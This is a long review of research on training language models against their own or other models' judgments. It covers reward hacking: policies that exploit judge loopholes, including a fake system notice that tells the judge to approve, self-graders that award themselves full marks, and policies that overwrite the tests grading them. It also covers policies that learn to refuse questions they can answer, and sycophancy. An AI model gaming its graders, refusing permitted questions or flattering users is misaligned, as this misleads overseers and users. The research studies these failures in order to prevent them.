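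The assumption clearly fails in the simplest kind of self-rewarding, where the model's scores train only its answers. The judge then has no objective of its own, so it constrains nothing. Even a judge with its own training can constrain at most as many directions as it has independent training gradients. The main run made about 12,000 calls to the solver, while the shared part of a 7-billion-parameter model has more than 6 billion directions. All the examples the Judge could in principle be given might constrain every direction, but a run of this size covers few of those examples.

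The theorem is also stricter than real training, which adds the three roles' objectives together, so a large gain for the Actor can outweigh a small loss for the Judge. The constraint is useful only if the Judge's training rewards accuracy, because a shared judge that learned to approve whatever the Actor wrote would not counteract exploitation.

The experiments don't settle the matter. On one set of planning tasks, the shared model succeeded 71% of the time and three separate models never did. Reward hacking would have raised the solver's success rate, so a rate of zero means that the separate models failed to learn, not that they cheated. The results on mistranslation are more relevant. Of the translations that the solver accepted, 35.7% misrepresented the task after training on the solver's result alone, 33.3% when Zhang and colleagues removed the Judge, and 6.4% with the full system.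 A judge trained on outside results seems to help a lot, but this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the shared weights.

### A late collapse, and a few true answers

Short training runs can make self-judging look safer than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the same model, with its current weights, then answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers to set the reward. Zhou's self-play runs, where the policy could not reason at length, had shown no such gain.

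Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well as using the live judge. This directly tested the claim that a judge should improve along with the policy, and it showed no clear benefit from updating the judge.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy wrote formulaic solutions that repeated the final answer or called it the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four models from different families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

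Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers gave the judge the correct answers to 10% of the training problems before asking for its judgment. When they did this for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly. This is surprising, because the judge could still reward the exploit on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor what the judge treats as correct.

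The form of the reward may be part of the explanation. Once the policy has learned to exploit the judge, most answers get a high probability of "Yes", and moving from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge has the true answer, it might give a wrong answer a probability of 0.01%, which lowers the reward by about 9.2 compared with 99%. Training used the raw differences between rewards, so a problem with a known answer could count about a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, if the policy sometimes got it right. An accept-or-reject reward would not give problems with known answers this extra weight, and training might then need more of them.

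### When the model's grade is its reward

Training in that experiment reinforced the answers but not the verdicts. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied what happens when training reinforces both. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of the reward instead of doing the task. In two conditions, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each completed a task and then graded their own work between 0 and 1. This grade was the reward in one condition, while an outside measure determined the reward in the other. In a control condition, the models gave no grade.

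In the first condition, a model gets the most reward by always giving itself full marks. Any honest grade below 1 lowers its reward, and giving full marks requires no skill at the task. Llama learned to do this quickly when summarizing news articles. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

Grade inflation, the average grade minus the measured quality, was about 0.92 on summaries when the grade was the reward. It was still about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The quality measure also exaggerates the inflation, because it counts word overlap with a reference summary and scores even good summaries low.

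Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right, so learning to cheat doesn't always stop a model from learning the task. Africa and Ting tested only two fairly small models on three tasks, and their setup made cheating unusually easy. The setup trained the models on the tokens of their own grades, an extreme case that developers can avoid by leaving those tokens out of training.

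### Training on a majority vote

A model can also judge its answers by comparing them with each other. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the most common final answer and 0 otherwise.

On two collections of problems, this worked about as well as training with the true answers. On a harder collection, performance at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that true answers eventually gave. Performance then fell sharply as the reward jumped, because the policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward, since 32 identical answers always win the vote.

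Other researchers have found the same collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports it for majority voting and two other forms of self-reward, on two sets of problems. With majority voting, the policy gave the answer 0 even after correct reasoning, as Qwen2.5-3B did in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the policy towards its most likely answer to each question, right or wrong.

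*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves theoretical guarantees for a reward equal to the log-probability the model gives its own answer, but this reward scores a confident mistake higher than a hesitant correct answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), part of the reported improvement from rewarding confidence may instead come from test questions appearing in the training data.

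A vote can't correct a model whose most common answer is wrong, so the early success still needs explaining. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) look at whole batches of questions instead of single ones. Each update combines many questions and changes weights that they all share. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

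The correct signals partly point in a common direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling a large batch therefore multiplies the useful signal by about four and the error by about two. If the errors have a common direction as well, they don't average out. The sideways error, relative to the size of the correct update, then approaches

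share of wrong labels × (size of errors / size of correct signals) × √(coherence of errors / coherence of correct signals)

where coherence is the average similarity between the directions for two different questions. With 40% wrong labels, and errors of the same size and coherence as the correct signals, the result is 0.4, however large the batch. With zero coherence, it is 0.

Wilson and colleagues measured how coherent the errors were on five models before training. Errors from majority voting were about as incoherent as those from a random reward. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The update kept its direction when up to 30% of the true labels were reversed at random, but lost it when the same share was reversed by a single rule based on answer length.

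This explains the early gains and suggests why they end. At first, the model's mistakes differ from question to question. Once it starts to answer 0 whatever the question, it repeats the same mistake across questions, and the errors reinforce each other. The measurements compare the two rewards only at particular points in training, and Wilson and colleagues found that the run with true answers still ended ahead. They also found that rewards favouring a certain kind of response on every question, such as those from a learned reward model, fell short of the correct direction. A judge that accepts wrong answers because they look plausible gives this kind of reward, so it may do harm sooner than a majority vote.

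Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse. Holding out 1% of the problems, with their true answers, was enough to find a good stopping point. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. Using fixed labels, set by the untrained model's votes, kept training stable. These labels contain errors, but the model can't change them during training by making its answers more consistent.

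### What self-play leaves untested

Self-play can leave weaknesses even when the reward is always correct. In Go, the rules decide the winner, and the program KataGo became stronger than any human by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program that researchers trained to defeat KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The attack succeeded even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

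KataGo had trained against versions of itself, which didn't use this strategy, so it lost too few games by misjudging ring-shaped groups for training to correct the error. Its developers later added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After another round of defence, another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version. Both rates are lower than against the undefended program, so the defence helped, but it fixed particular examples of the weakness without removing it.

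A verifier that trains alongside a policy has a similar limitation. It learns from the answers the policy currently writes, so its accuracy on those is weak evidence of its accuracy on other answers that might exploit it. The comparison isn't exact, because an adversary trained to beat a fixed opponent found KataGo's weakness, which ordinary self-play never did. But a policy trained against a judge is much like that adversary, since it earns reward for any answer the judge overrates.

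### Which outside anchors made the difference

Freezing the judge is not enough by itself. It stops the policy and the judge from drifting together towards a worthless answer, which is why fixed labels helped with majority voting, but the frozen judge in RLSR failed under three of its four instructions. A frozen judge still scores new answers and can overrate them, whereas a fixed label doesn't depend on what the policy writes.

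The more reliable anchor is information about correctness that the policy can't influence and that training continues to receive as the policy's answers change. DeepSeekMath-V2 got this information from expert grades and checks, URPO from preference rankings and checked problems, and the planning experiment from the solver. Rentschler and Roberts provide the best causal evidence because they varied the share of known answers and kept the rest of the method the same. Their result also suggests that the anchor can be small. In the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, 1% of the answers were used only to decide when to stop training, which preserved the gains made so far but did not allow training to continue.

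Using human data only at the start seems to be a weaker safeguard. The two rounds in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* went well, but the collapses elsewhere came late, so two rounds may have been too few to reveal one. The evidence for small anchors comes from mathematics, where a response can be checked against a single correct answer. For essays or advice, the anchor is usually human preference, and people can prefer the same superficial qualities that the judge rewards.

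## Which of the judge's errors a policy finds, and which spread to new questions

A judge may wrongly accept many kinds of answer, but training can only reinforce the ones that the policy writes. Huang and colleagues' original judge, for example, often accepted empty symbols, but the policy they trained against it never learned to submit them. A list of a judge's errors therefore doesn't show which ones a policy will learn to exploit.

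In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin predict this from two numbers that a developer can measure before training. One is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain a given pattern, and the other is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Their product is the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of responses in a training step, it gives the number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start:

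exposure per step = responses per step × share with the pattern × false-positive rate

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. If it produces a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts that pattern 61% of the time, the pattern is rewarded about 256 × 0.04 × 0.61 = 6.2 times per step. A pattern produced 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. Accepting the second pattern is the judge's worse error, but the policy should learn to exploit the first one sooner.

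### Planting fourteen patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, mathematics problems and seven judges. Each judge received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Several still accepted a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a fake system notice with an instruction to give a positive verdict. The researchers collected 14 such patterns and measured how often each judge accepted them on 471 problems.

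On its own, the policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded them about 0.03 times per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then trained each policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward.

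The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. Above that level, the number of steps before exploitation was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, which would be about 45 steps for the first pattern in the example and about 120 for the second.

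The false-positive rate alone still predicted well whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and a higher exposure about 97% of the time. Exposure was most useful for predicting which of several bad patterns the policy would end up exploiting.

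In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary training data would contain. Six further runs used only two patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had the advantage in exposure and the other in either false-positive rate or frequency, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

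| Judge | Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
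| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

Exposure named the winner in all six runs. Exploitation came somewhat earlier than the central prediction each time, but within the recorded range.

The same measure explains why, in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate model that judge was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against each judge, all three exploited the fine-tuned judge. Only one exploited the original, and it was the only one with a pattern whose exposure under that judge exceeded 1.92.

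### Why exploitation occurred only on hard questions

Each policy trained either on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, or on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Only policies trained on hard problems exploited the judge, and they did so in seven of 12 matched pairs of runs.

Part of the reason is that GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

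√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

where 7/8 comes from the way the software calculates the standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. The formula gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7, so an accepted exploit changed the policy much more on a hard problem.

The judge also has to accept the pattern more often than it accepts the group as a whole, because otherwise the pattern's average advantage isn't positive. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 61% does far better than average on hard problems, where the judge accepts 20% of answers. On easy problems it does slightly worse than average, so training makes it less common. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. An exposure score that included the comparison with the group separated exploited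 from unexploited patterns even better than plain exposure did.

The comparison with the group also explains why the first exploit does not always last. Once a policy answers mostly with a lone brace that the judge accepts 69% of the time, the group's average acceptance rate approaches 69%. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 86% then has an advantage over the brace, provided the policy still produces that pattern sometimes. "Thought process:" replaced the brace in this way in both runs with that pair. In all six runs where a second pattern took hold, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Exposure at the start predicts the first exploit, but a developer who blocks only that one may soon see another that the judge accepts more often.

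### Exploits that nobody planted

Planting a pattern shows what happens when it is common enough, but not how often patterns become common by themselves, as they sometimes do. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought process:", and an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty answers. They also review an experiment where policies could overwrite the tests that graded their programs. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Training on another model's text can therefore raise exposure without anyone intending it.

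Timing is harder to predict across policies and training setups. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that cheats more before training can take longer to reach the point where cheating dominates, and that changing the training recipe can greatly change when the same starting policy reaches it. The timing formula in *Which Loopholes Get Found* comes from one original model and one training recipe. Its ranking of patterns within a run may hold more widely than the step counts it predicts.

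Newer judges also accept fewer of these strange patterns. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only the lone brace, which it accepted on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and everything else on less than 1%, too little to make a training run worthwhile.

By contrast, a policy makes plausible mistakes all the time. In Zhou's main experiment, about half of the untrained policy's answers were mistakes that the judge accepted, which would be about 130 per step in a batch of 256. These mistakes are too varied to count as one pattern, but their frequency makes it less surprising that policies in Zhou's and Wang's experiments learned fluent wrong solutions without any planting.

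The damage an exploit does depends on what the policy has to do to produce it. Egashira and colleagues extended their experiments with the planted words "python" and "Certainly" to many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they calculated whether answers containing it originally scored above or below average on the true reward. Rewarding a common phrase from worse answers made training collapse, while rewarding a common phrase from better answers only made it level off too early. Rare phrases from worse answers mostly faded away. Rare phrases from better answers could still become common, because training on correct answers also reinforced them.

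### Wrong answers that many questions accept

Exposure averages a pattern's rewards over all questions, but a judge may accept the same wrong answer on one question and reject it on another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a very small model (about 100,000 parameters) whose behaviour they could calculate exactly. The model answered 64 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers. On each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number. At one extreme, every problem had its own accepted wrong number, and at the other, all 64 shared one. The false-positive rate was the same in both cases.

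Before training, about 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted error, this proportion fell to 2.5% after training, and accuracy reached 97%. When all the problems had the same accepted error, the proportion averaged 16% after training, and accuracy was 84%. These runs varied widely, and their median was 11%, so this result alone doesn't show that training amplified the error. The evidence is clearer with a version of GRPO, where the proportion fell by about 10 percentage points with separate errors and rose by 66 points with the shared one.

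The cause is that all the problems use the same weights. If training makes the answer 47 more likely on one problem, it tends to make 47 more likely on others too. A problem that accepts 47 pushes it up, and a problem that rejects it pushes it down. In a simplified case, let V be the share of the model's answers that the checker currently accepts, and let u be the share of the model's "47" answers that fall on problems where the checker accepts 47. An accepted 47 earns 1 − V more than average and a rejected one earns V less, so the combined push is

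u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Suppose the checker accepts half of the model's answers (V = 0.5). If 80% of the model's 47s are on problems where the checker accepts 47 (u = 0.8), the push is u − V = +0.3, and the error becomes more common. If only 10% are, the push is −0.4, and the error becomes less common. As training raises V, an error needs a larger u to keep growing.

Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network to confirm that the shared weights caused the effect. The number of problems sharing an error then made almost no difference. But the formula covers only one of several effects of about the same size. At high learning rates, even errors specific to one problem grew.

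In another test, the checker accepted both kinds of error, and the researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Accuracy was 98.7% when they removed the error that all problems shared and 90.9% when they removed the separate errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference.

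A two-digit number is a crude stand-in for a type of error, and the researchers had planted these errors in the model beforehand. Still, the result suggests that an opening brace, which a flawed judge may accept on most questions, should spread to new questions much more easily than a mistaken belief about a single fact.

### What carries over to new questions

Yue and Vance tested this with real language models in 814 GRPO runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 750 short factual questions at a time and tested them on about as many new ones. The policy could earn half a point by replying "I don't know". The graders included an answer key, five reference-free judges about the same size as the policies, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose.

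One artificial grader rewarded a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, and nothing in the question or the answer indicated which. After training, it rewarded 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, because the policy had memorized which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions it rewarded 35–36%, the rate expected by chance. Real judges gave a similar result. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but the difference fell to 3 points on new questions.

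Correct judgments about single answers hardly carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one, which answered each question 32 times and said "I don't know" where its answers agreed least. Both declined the same number of questions. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, those trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained by a judge that saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above it. These graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. Training had mostly taught the policy to act on its own uncertainty without answering 32 times.

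### The twelve answers about former states

A judge's low confidence on a whole kind of question had a much larger effect. At its normal setting, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer every question. To teach a policy when to say "I don't know", the researchers made the judge stricter, until it accepted only about 35% of answers. For Llama, this meant accepting only answers to which the judge gave at least a 98% probability of being correct. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

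Llama's 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that it answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The 98% refusal rate reported earlier comes from questions about 270 other former states. Llama had known the capitals of 187 of them before training. It declined only 1% of questions about the capitals it had known for 65 present-day countries.

To check whether the 12 answers were responsible, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12. The table shows the share of known capitals of former states that each policy then declined to name.

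| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The model stopped giving some of the capitals even when the grader accepted all 12 answers, because the grader was strict about everything else. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusals on the capitals from 5% to 90%. Its overall rate of "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer monitoring only that rate would have missed the change.

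When the judge rejected correct answers to one kind of question more often than another, the policy learned to decline most questions of the first kind and answer nearly all of the second. For example, the strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama policy trained by this judge declined 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. It declined to give 62% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

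Training changed when the policies answered, but they could still name nearly all the capitals they refused to give. When the researchers prevented them from writing "I don't know", Llama named 95% of these capitals correctly and Qwen 90%, pooled over four strict judges.

The effect also appeared on questions such as "In what country is X?", where the strict judges had rejected many correct answers too. After training, Llama declined 83% of the new questions of this type that it had previously answered correctly and almost unanimously. Policies trained with equally strict but random rejections declined 42%, and those trained with the answer key declined 3%.

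### Why some errors stay local and others spread

The policy has no verdict on a new question, so it can apply what it learned only if something in the question or in its own answer indicates that it applies. Nothing in an unfamiliar question indicates that the judge would accept a particular wrong name, but the words "capital of the Ottoman Empire" do identify a kind of question. The policy can also recognize or produce a long answer on any subject.

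Yue and Vance measured how far each error spread to new questions by dividing its effect on those questions by its effect on the training questions. A value of 1 would mean the error spread completely.

| Error in the grader | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewards arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejects correct answers to a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Rewards wrong answers that other judges don't | 0.09 |
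| Rewards wrong answers, including those other judges also reward | 0.26 |
| Rewards long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Errors that judges share carried over to new questions more than errors particular to one judge, and half to two thirds of the shared part came from the form of the answer or the kind of question. A direct test found no difference between wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals in whether they spread. Both kinds did spread, as with the capitals (wrongly rejected) and the long answers (wrongly rewarded).

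A change in the form of answers isn't always harmful. Under the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became correct. But a small Granite policy learned one invented sentence that its judge accepted, and gave it as the answer to 590 of 718 new questions. That run had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The main experiments had this penalty, and the policies' answers to new questions changed much more without it, so errors may spread more widely when training is less constrained.

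These results are relevant to the dispute about shared origin. If a policy and its judge are both wrong about one fact, training may strengthen that error without making the policy worse on other questions. But a shared bias toward a certain style, or a shared doubt about a category, can affect questions that never appeared in training. In Zhou's self-play runs, the judge also accepted more wrong answers on problems outside the training set, which is more consistent with the policy learning a style than memorizing individual mistakes.

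### A vote by judges and a vote by the policy

Using five judges instead of one did not stop policies from learning to decline questions about capitals they knew. Yue and Vance trained policies with a majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, as the single judges were. The vote distinguished right from wrong answers better than its members did, but the judges were similarly inclined to reject answers about former states, and the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 in the training set. After training, the Qwen policy declined to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy declined to name 95%. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

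Training on the policy's own votes worked much better. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, their answer was accepted as correct. Otherwise the policy earned credit only for "I don't know". On average, policies trained this way scored 0.2 points lower than those trained with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). They lost only 9–11% of the former-state capitals they had known.

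This is consistent with the collapses under majority voting described earlier, because the votes here were fixed in advance, as in the stable runs by Shafayat and colleagues. The training also had a more modest goal, since the policies learned to choose among answers they already gave, and the vote could only reward answers they already favoured. Policies trained by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own vote, and policies trained by the judge that saw the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher.

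The vote also depends on the policy being reasonably calibrated. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen was so overconfident that its majority answer reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. When the reward required only 20 samples to agree, Qwen learned to answer nearly every question and scored 3.4 points lower than a policy trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed the gap, but a developer would need some questions with known answers to discover that 20 was too low.

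## Whether training against a judge produces flattery

A policy can recognize a user's stated opinion in a question on any subject. If a judge gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, the policy can learn to agree on new questions too, just as policies learned to write long answers or to decline a whole category of questions. This is the usual explanation for sycophancy, telling people what they seem to want to hear at the cost of accuracy. But some language models agreed with users before any judge had scored their answers.

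Flattering the user is different from flattering the grader, except when users rate the answers they receive. When a paid rater or an AI judge does the grading, the policy scores highest by pleasing that grader, and this flatters the user only if the grader rewards agreement with the user. A policy can also please a grader in ways unrelated to the user's opinion, such as praising its own answer. In the mathematics experiments, users stated no beliefs, so the policies learned to please a judge without becoming sycophantic. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy with verbosity, as a surface feature that correlates with reward, and put manipulation of the judge in a separate class.

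### Tests written by language models

Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic made sycophancy a standard subject of testing with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave a language model a description of a behaviour and a few examples, and had it write multiple-choice questions. In a second step, a model determined which answer showed the behaviour, so that the researchers could filter out unclear questions. Crowd workers spot-checked the results.

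The sycophancy test puts a short, model-written biography of an imaginary user before each question on politics, philosophy or language research. In one example, Alice, a researcher, says that recent work on text generation has been going well, then asks whether the assistant thinks most of it is on the wrong track. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.

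The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) recounts in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* that agreement with the user rose steeply with model size, hardly depended on the amount of RLHF, and was already present with no RLHF. The preference model that served as the judge (a reward model fitted to comparisons) favoured agreeing answers, as expected, but 1,000 steps of training against it changed the rate of agreement by less than 5 points.

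OpenAI's base models gave a different result. On the questions about language research, nostalgebraist found that the base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and that larger models were no more sycophantic. An OpenAI researcher then reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Perez suggested that the two analyses had used different statistics, but switching to the original statistic hardly changed the results. Two later models trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

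### What such tests can miss

A filtering model can only remove bad questions, so it can't make up for those the writing model never produced. If both models associate a behaviour with the same few forms, the test will omit the others. The crowd workers saw only the questions the models had written, so they couldn't correct the omission either.

*Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* (2024) compares model-written and human-written questions in another part of the same collection. That part has 24,500 questions on 16 topics such as power-seeking, and people wrote about a third of them. GPT-3.5's answers differed between the two kinds by 14 points on average, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

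Part of that gap may come from labelling errors. The answer keys for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories were entirely inverted, and an inverted key turns 12% into 88%. Some model-written options also contained hints such as "(CORRECT)". A newer model wrote replacement questions that narrowed the average gap to 2–3 points, but only after the researchers gave it topics from the human-written questions. The original model-written questions had therefore probably missed some topics that people asked about.

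The human-written questions had faults too. A GPT-4o-mini judge rated them 7.2 out of 10 on average, and the model-written questions 8.1. These scores don't settle which questions are better, because the judge may share the writing model's standards even though it came from another developer. The comparison also left out the sycophancy questions, for which a model wrote the biographies but the opinions at issue came from existing surveys.

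Newer tests still rely on models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,298 messages meant to tempt an assistant into agreeing, each with an assigned tactic such as emotional pressure or flattery. Two other models, which weren't told the assigned tactics, both identified the assigned tactic as dominant in only 23% of a sample. The messages may still tempt assistants to agree, but they are weak evidence about which tactic works.

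### What people and preference models reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants with more natural requests, such as asking for comments on a poem or an argument. All five gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

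"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback could cause flattery, using 266 misconceptions with three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing agreement. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction to the agreement, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

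The experiment favoured the sycophantic answers. A related preference model chose each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were not selected this way. The 95% and 45% rates therefore show how the judge responds to unusually persuasive agreement, and ordinary agreement would probably win less often.

Optimizing against the preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on texts became more biased toward the user's opinion. The policy was already sycophantic when this training began.

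A harder test started from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 preference model ranked highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. The preference model therefore ranked sycophantic answers above available truthful ones for many misconceptions. It did better when the researchers added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, so its preference for agreement depended partly on what the user seemed to want.

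Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so a preference for agreeable answers in human data isn't necessarily a preference for flattery. In three collections of human preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

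In HH-RLHF, the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. For those invalid claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. People's preference for unwarranted agreement therefore varies a lot with who rates the answers and how. A policy could learn to agree too often even from sound preferences, if most users in the data are right and it learns "agree" instead of "agree when the user is right".

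### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for when a preference model's taste becomes the policy's behaviour. They treat training as ideal optimization that raises reward while limiting the distance from the starting policy. Each answer's probability is then multiplied by e^(s × reward) and rescaled, where s is the strength of the optimization. If the starting policy agrees with a false belief with probability p, the new probability of agreement is

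p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

where A and C are the average values of e^(s × reward) for agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when A is larger than C.

Suppose the policy agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 1, corrections score 0, and s is 1. Then A is 2.72 and C is 1, so training raises agreement to 54%. If corrections score higher, the same training makes agreement less common. A policy that never agrees stays at zero whatever the judge prefers, because it can't exploit a pattern it never produces. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

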